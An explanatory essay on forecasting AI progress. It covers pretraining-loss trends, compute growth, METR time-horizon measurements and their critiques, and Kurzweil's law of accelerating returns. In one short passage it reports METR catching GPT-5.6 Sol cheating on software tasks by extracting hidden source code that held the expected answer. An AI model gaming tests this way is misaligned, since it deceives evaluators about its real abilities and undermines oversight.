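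Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for GPT-6.2. With natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for GPT-6.2. Pachocki reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He added that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

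In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This is surprising under a scaling law. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the loss should fall by a smaller amount each year. For the yearly fall to grow, compute or methods must have started to improve much faster, or OpenAI must have been catching up on improvements it could have made earlier.

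There is good evidence that developers lost time in scaling pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its products only through later training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* states that developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5, which took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that GPT-5 broke this pattern, while the industry kept building data centers.

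gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, that this history explains most of the jump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could also use computing capacity that had built up while its training runs stayed small. Gw thought that anyone claiming a deeper change should first rule out this explanation, and faulted METR for leaving it out.

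The long plateau makes the factor of seven look more dramatic than it is. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-6.2 in the autumn of 2026, loss fell by about 0.23, or nearly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average. OpenAI gives an explanation similar to gw's, attributing most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and only a small part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

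Measurement problems could also distort the curve. According to the newsletter thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that its shape may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can raise the loss per token even if the model is no worse. That could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it cannot explain a break in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and tokens and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

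The largest uncertainty is the floor on the loss, which nobody knows. The table shows how much more effective compute it would take to lower the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76. It uses the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, though they measured it on different text.

| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 6-fold |
| 0.5 | about 17-fold |
| 0.6 | about 65-fold |

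The same record is therefore consistent with anything from a modest to an enormous improvement. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the minimum, and each small reduction there to bring a larger gain in ability.

### Kaplan's reply

OpenAI had published its record to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he released Anthropic's own loss curve. His work on scaling laws had made loss a standard measure. He called it an excellent research tool but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

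The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures from Kaplan's comparison in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. The OpenAI figures can be checked against Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which lists scores of 128.8 for GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3. That gap is 18 points instead of Anthropic's 22, but it is still very large for two models with nearly the same loss.

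Kaplan is right that loss alone is a poor guide to ability. OpenAI itself had noted that written reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. But Kaplan's table also contains evidence that loss matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the long training in reasoning that OpenAI gave to o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher than the other.

Models with equal loss may have used very different amounts of compute. Reinforcement learning takes compute because a model has to make many long attempts at each problem and often learns only whether the final answer was right. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it said it had increased the compute for this stage tenfold, along with the compute the model uses to think about each question. Some of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 therefore came from computing power that is not reflected in the loss.

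In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in reasoning models that anyone can download does not show up in their pretraining loss. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from outside pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' closed models, because those companies may divide their effort differently.

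Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2022. Those Claude models therefore had at most about five times GPT-4's training compute, though they are vastly more capable. According to a note that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic had said that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

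Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. If so, studies that relied on those estimates credited compute with gains that came from better methods, and algorithmic progress was even faster than they found.

Yet he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, most of which never lead to a released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only a minority of it on the final training of the models it released. A developer can therefore need far more compute to discover an efficient method than to use it.

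### The contribution of better chips

The yearly growth factors show roughly how much of the recent gain came from better chips. Alexander reported that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. That includes a tripling from better methods, so physical training compute grew about 3.6-fold. By Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025, better price-performance contributed a factor of 1.49 to that growth, and larger budgets contributed the remaining factor of 2.4. As with chip sales, each factor's share of the growth is its share of the doublings.

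| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share if methods improve 3-fold a year | Share if they improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips for the money | 1.49 | 17 percent | 13 percent |
| Larger budgets | 2.4 | 37 percent | 29 percent |
| Better methods | 3 or 6 | 46 percent | 58 percent |

On these figures, better chips supplied about a sixth of the recent growth. If chips had stopped improving and nothing else had changed, effective compute would still have grown about sevenfold a year. In the fields Grace studied, hardware contributed half or more of the progress in the decades before 2013. Chips now explain less of the growth because their price-performance improves no faster than it used to, while budgets and methods have improved much faster.

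The shares are rough because the growth rates come from different periods and different groups of models. They also separate factors that depend on one another. Transformers would have brought little benefit on the computers of 1990, and fewer companies would have spent billions of dollars on chips if each dollar had bought as little computation as it did then. Cheaper chips therefore contributed more than a sixth, in the sense that the rest of the progress depended on them.

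Forecasters can still expect more compute to produce better software, at least for programs that learn or search, but Moore's law alone is a poor guide to how fast that software will improve. If budgets stayed flat and algorithms improved at the slower estimated rate, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and almost three quarters of that growth would come from better algorithms. This assumes researchers could keep finding better algorithms at the same rate with far fewer new computers to experiment on.

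## Trends in the tasks that AI systems can complete

Many forecasters now measure what AI systems can do each year and extrapolate from that rather than from hardware, because neither growth in effective compute nor pretraining loss shows which jobs a program will be able to do. A trend in ability already includes the effects of better chips, larger budgets and better methods, so forecasters do not need to estimate how much each contributed. The trend can still break if the gains from one of them run out.

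Few measures of AI performance stay useful for long, because most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a top score. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. GPT-2 scored 32 percent, when guessing would earn 25, and GPT-4 scored 86 percent. Since 2024 all the leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent, and about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast how the AI systems of 2027 will score on benchmarks hard enough to challenge them, because those benchmarks do not exist yet.

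### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time people take to do them. This scale has no upper limit. The evaluation group METR, where most of the researchers work, has used it since.

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster.
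2. They paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
3. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, using tools to write and run code. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure.
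4. For each system they fitted a logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and the fit supplies h and β.
5. At t = h the curve gives p = 0.5, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If a system has a horizon of one hour and β is 1, it should complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 67 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. With a larger β, the success rate falls more sharply around one hour.

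A one-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI system takes to do it. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a task must be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

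### The doubling time

The 50 percent horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a plausible range of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter but had doubled at almost the same rate. The researchers trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

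In January 2026 METR revised the measurements, using 228 tasks and more than doubling the number that take people eight hours or longer. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but progress since 2023 now looked faster.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2026 revision, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

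Some of this acceleration came from the change in tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks were better but acknowledged that they measure a slightly different quantity.

A check against later models also suggests that the original trend was too slow. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a line only to leading models released before late February 2025, when the first coding agents arrived, and compared its predictions with the eight leading models that followed. All eight exceeded their predicted horizons, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. At a doubling every seven months, that is about 13 months ahead of the trend.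 Changes in the tasks may explain part of the gap, and the comparison stops at models released in April 2026. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used a different benchmark and a language model's guesses of how long people would take, also found faster growth, with a doubling about every five months.

### Estimates for the models of 2026

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
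| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to use |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no reliable estimate | 11 to over 270 hours |

The first two rows come from the January revision. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

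The ranges widen because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained to show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Malo and colleagues report an estimate of about 17 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

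The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and that the longest ones are probably too high, because the largest in a set of noisy estimates tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30 percent, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

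In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts, and METR trusted neither figure. By September, METR (2026) was assessing Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, chosen for being long and difficult.

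### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the calculation is short.

1. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/12, or 13.9.
2. That is log₂(13.9), or 3.8 doublings.
3. At 207 days each they take 786 days, which gives spring 2028. At 131 days they take 498 days, which gives mid-2027.

The starting point matters about as much as the rate.

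| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | late 2028 | late 2027 |
| 12 hours | spring 2028 | mid-2027 |
| 66 hours | late 2026 | mid-2026 |

Malo and colleagues extrapolated from the fitted line instead of from one model. At 50 percent success, the trend since 2023 reaches a month of work in September 2027, and the trend since 2019 reaches it in November 2028. At 80 percent success, the dates are September 2028 and August 2030. The original paper put the 50 percent date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. With about a year of new data, the trend since 2023 gives a date before that range, and the trend since 2019 gives a date near its start.

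These dates apply to a certain kind of test. An AI system that completes half of METR's month-long software tasks may still be unable to do a month of a particular programmer's work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measurements stop in spring 2026 for most purposes, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, covers later models. Its method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The predicted score of model i on test j is

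σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50 percent. A program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the known results at once. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may have no useful test in common, since GPT-4 fails everything on the hard tests and the 2026 model gets everything right on the easy ones. But models released between them have taken both kinds of test, and those results make it possible to place GPT-4 and the 2026 model on the same scale.

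The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but its units are arbitrary, so a gap of ten points does not stand for any particular amount of work. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this is true of every measure of AI ability, because none has equal steps as a thermometer does. In his view, benchmarks can usually rank two models correctly but cannot show how much better one is. If he is right, nobody can say whether ability is accelerating, even when a score is. The main advantage of METR's scale is that its unit, hours of human work, has a meaning outside the test. But going from one minute to two may not be the same size of step as going from one week to two.

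### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Even with that caution, forecasters can compare how well different curves predict the scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the programming test WeirdML V2. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Because the METR measure is logarithmic, a straight line on it means that the horizon grows exponentially.

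Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more data point and repeated. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly. Farmer and Lafond ran a similar test on the costs of technologies.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. A ten-year forecast would need one, because the lines and curves give similar predictions for the next few months but very different ones later.

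WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. Its data also cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

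*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace came from reinforcement learning and would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. A developer can increase this kind of training tenfold while it is a small part of the compute budget, but not once it is a large part. Anthropic showed little sign of a slowdown by October 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks there and judged that progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times).

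### Artificial tasks and hired programmers

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the time horizon shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. The tasks differ from real work because software scores them automatically, they involve no other people, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues had listed these differences themselves and rated the tasks for messiness. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. Witkin thinks that should have been the main result.

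Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but that their success had risen at a similar rate. This is a fair defence of the doubling time, but not of the horizons themselves. A reader who takes a horizon of "12 hours" to mean 12 hours of ordinary office work will be badly misled.

Witkin's other main complaint is about the people METR timed. METR recruited them largely through its employees' contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed. If they took three times as long as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be unaffected. The projected date for a month of work would be log₂(3), or 1.6, doublings later, which is about seven months at the faster rate.

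*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for failed attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. That error would affect the doubling time only if it varied with task length. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

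Some models may also have seen the answers during training. Witkin found that about a third of the task families he could identify in METR's largest set had public solutions. When METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, most changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because it had done so well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores were genuine, but the model's original horizon still depended heavily on a few tasks.

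In a small METR trial on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. METR therefore interprets its task lengths as the time a new employee or freelancer with no background knowledge would need. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to roughly one to three hours of an experienced employee's time.

Figures from real work are in the same region. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do, and says the gap is growing, at least at 80 percent success. He is right about the level. The rate is less clear, because OpenAI's figures also show fast improvement:

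| Length of task | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at these modest success rates had more than doubled in seven months. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

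Automatic scoring also overstates what the models can do. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark.

METR responded to the shortage of long and open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The November update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while judgment lagged behind coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

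### The 50 percent threshold

When METR published the result for Mythos Preview in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He wrote that unreliability had been the main weakness of these systems, and that a graph based on a 50 percent success rate does not address it. He also mocked the assumption that the doubling would continue, comparing it to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doing so until college.

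METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could spoil the result. It expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow the same trend, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Marcus is surely right that the doubling will end, but his comparison with a baby doesn't help predict when. METR has seen no slowing so far, and the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from its early part.

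The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a way to estimate the missing horizons. He assumes that an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, which acts as a half-life. If a system has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

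Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 99 percent, the ratio of logarithms is 0.0145, so the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon. The table applies this calculation to a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours. The last column gives the time until the stricter horizon also reaches 12 hours, if both horizons double every 131 days.

| Success rate | Horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12 hours | none |
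| 80 percent | 3.9 hours | 7 months |
| 90 percent | 1.8 hours | 12 months |
| 99 percent | 10 minutes | 2.2 years |
| 99.9 percent | 1 minute | 3.4 years |

This quantifies Marcus's objection. A system that can do a day and a half of work half the time can be trusted with only ten minutes of work if it must fail less than once in a hundred attempts. It also limits the objection, because if the trend holds, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes a little over a year.

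Ord's model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. But it may overestimate 80 percent horizons. It predicts that they are about a third as long as 50 percent horizons, while the measured ratio was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than a fifth for Mythos Preview. METR found that other reasonable curves can double the 80 percent horizons of recent models, which would remove most of the discrepancy.

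There is also evidence that failure is less random than the model implies. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group. An employer who could tell in advance which group a task was in would get much more reliable work from GPT-5 than its average success rate suggests.

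People fail at long tasks too. Of 558 timed attempts at METR's longer tasks, 286 succeeded, or about half. Human success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's constant-rate formula predicts, perhaps because people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Averaging people of different ability may also explain part of the difference. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the formula's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25 percent, but the correct figure is 0.4 percent, so the difference is larger than he says.

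*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concludes from such data that a fixed success threshold is unfair to AI. When AI systems are judged against people's own success rates, their time horizons have grown faster than METR's trend and could match human horizons in about 2026 or 2027. METR gives the human success rates little weight because the people it hired had little incentive to persist with long tasks.

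### Measuring ability by expenditure

The time horizon also leaves out cost, since it sets no common budget for people and AI systems. It scores each attempt as a success or a failure, however close it came. In July 2026 METR proposed an alternative called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI system would improve something by the same amount. Below that budget the AI system would achieve more for the money, and above it the person would.

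The NanoGPT speedrun is a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading contributors suggested that each further 1 percent gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR had six AI models try to improve a record from March 2026, spending up to about $10,000 on each, mostly for experiments on rented chips.

The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed the results again. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports gains of about 1 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and says the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. At the human rate, that amount buys a speedup of about 1.3 percent.

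These amounts are small compared with the labor people had already put into the competition, and METR concluded that agents working alone had not dramatically changed its progress. The test did not cover people working with AI. The human cost is a rough guess from very few interviews, though METR expects the models to rank the same with a different figure. The measure also stops applying once an AI system is cheaper than people at every budget, because the two lines then never cross and the system has no expenditure horizon.

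## Whether technological change feeds on itself

AI systems have improved faster since 2023, possibly because they now help build their successors. Kurzweil based his forecasts on such feedback about two decades earlier. This feedback speeds up progress only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of research, which economists have measured for Moore's law.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

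Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and sorted them into five technologies. Electromechanical calculators, such as those used in the 1890 US census, came first. Machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors followed. Moore's law describes only the fifth technology, the integrated circuit. Each technology followed an S-curve, and when one approached its limits, engineers moved to another that was still improving. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over.

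He attributes the pattern to two kinds of feedback. People use the tools of one stage to make those of the next, so better tools bring faster progress. And as a technology becomes more useful, people put more money and effort into improving it.

Kurzweil put the idea that technological change feeds on itself into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In them, V is the computing speed that a dollar buys, W is knowledge about how to build computers, and the c's are constants.

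1. Better knowledge makes better computers: V = c₁W.
2. Better computers add to knowledge faster: dW/dt = c₂V.
3. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W.
4. The solution is W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start.

Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of ln 2/(c₁c₂). This feedback alone produces only steady doubling, as in Moore's law.

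To get faster growth, Kurzweil added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that they also grow exponentially: N = c₃ × e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources as well as speed, so dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution becomes

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If resources grow by 7 percent a year, they double every decade, and the doubling time of knowledge, W, halves every decade. Kurzweil also considered stronger feedback, such as dW/dt = W², which makes knowledge infinite at a definite date. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thought a double exponential matched the data.

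The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling times it implies can be compared with those that Nordhaus, Coyle and Hampton, and Epoch AI measured.

| Around | Kurzweil's formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1970 | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 1980 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
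| 1990 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 2000 | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 2010 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years (ordinary processors), 2.1 years (GPUs) |
| 2024 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years (AI chips) |

Kurzweil was writing at the end of the two fastest decades on record, and his formula has since proved far too optimistic. For 2025 it predicts 5 × 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090 supplies about 5 × 10^13 for that price, a thousand times less. Even with 4-bit numbers, it falls short by a factor of tens. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.

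His idea that one technology takes over from another has held up better than his formula, and GPUs are the latest example. But GPUs are silicon chips too, and nothing has yet replaced silicon chips the way they replaced vacuum tubes.

### The claim of 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil applies the law to technology as a whole. He wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The total depends on how one counts the progress within each decade.

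| Method | Calculation | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its final rate | 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) | 20,460 |
| Each decade at its starting rate | 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) | 10,230 |
| Continuous growth | 10/ln 2 × (1,024 − 1) | about 14,800 |

The rate rises throughout each decade, so the calculation should assume continuous growth, which gives about 14,800 years of progress. Kurzweil seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade. He also wrote that the first 25 years would bring a century of progress, which is exactly what the final rates give: 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. With continuous growth, the first 25 years bring about 67 years of progress, and a full century of progress takes until about 2031.

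The slip makes little difference to his conclusion, since 14,800 years of progress in a century would still be astonishing. He also thought the acceleration was itself increasing, which would raise the total. The larger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress at the rate of 2001, so nobody can check whether the world has since had 25 years of it or 67.

### Disputes over the evidence for acceleration

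For evidence beyond computing, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones, from the first cells to the computer. He plotted the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the earlier one happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell near a straight line, and the time between milestones shrank toward the present.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected 13 such lists of milestones himself and used them in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to them and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he criticized Kurzweil's use of the milestones, which are subjective choices.

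The choice of events can produce the straight line by itself. Suppose a historian remembers recent events better than distant ones and lists one from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. A historian in the year 1500 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line and found history speeding up toward 1500. The charts are therefore weak evidence for acceleration, although few people dispute that technology has changed faster since 1800 than it did in the Stone Age.

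In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann doubted that technological change has accelerated even in the recent past. He compared his own lifetime, which began in 1956, with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and during her life child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann had seen rapid progress mainly in information technology. He argued that singularitarians take Moore's law from semiconductors and apply it to medicine and brain science, where nothing guarantees it. For example, a chip that measures more substances in a drop of blood gives doctors more data, but they already have more than they can use.

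Nordmann's list of inventions is as selective as Kurzweil's milestones, and readers of the article answered with long lists of their own. Progress measured by child mortality is also bound to look slower over time, because after mortality has fallen by 80 percent, a second fall of 80 percent saves only a fifth as many children. His point about medicine is a stronger objection, because feedback in computing speeds up another field only if a lack of computing was holding that field back.

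In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" might slow progress. As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they find more to explain and need ever more specialized knowledge to explain it. Allen and Greaves expected this to delay human-level software, because they thought programmers would first need a much deeper understanding of how minds work.

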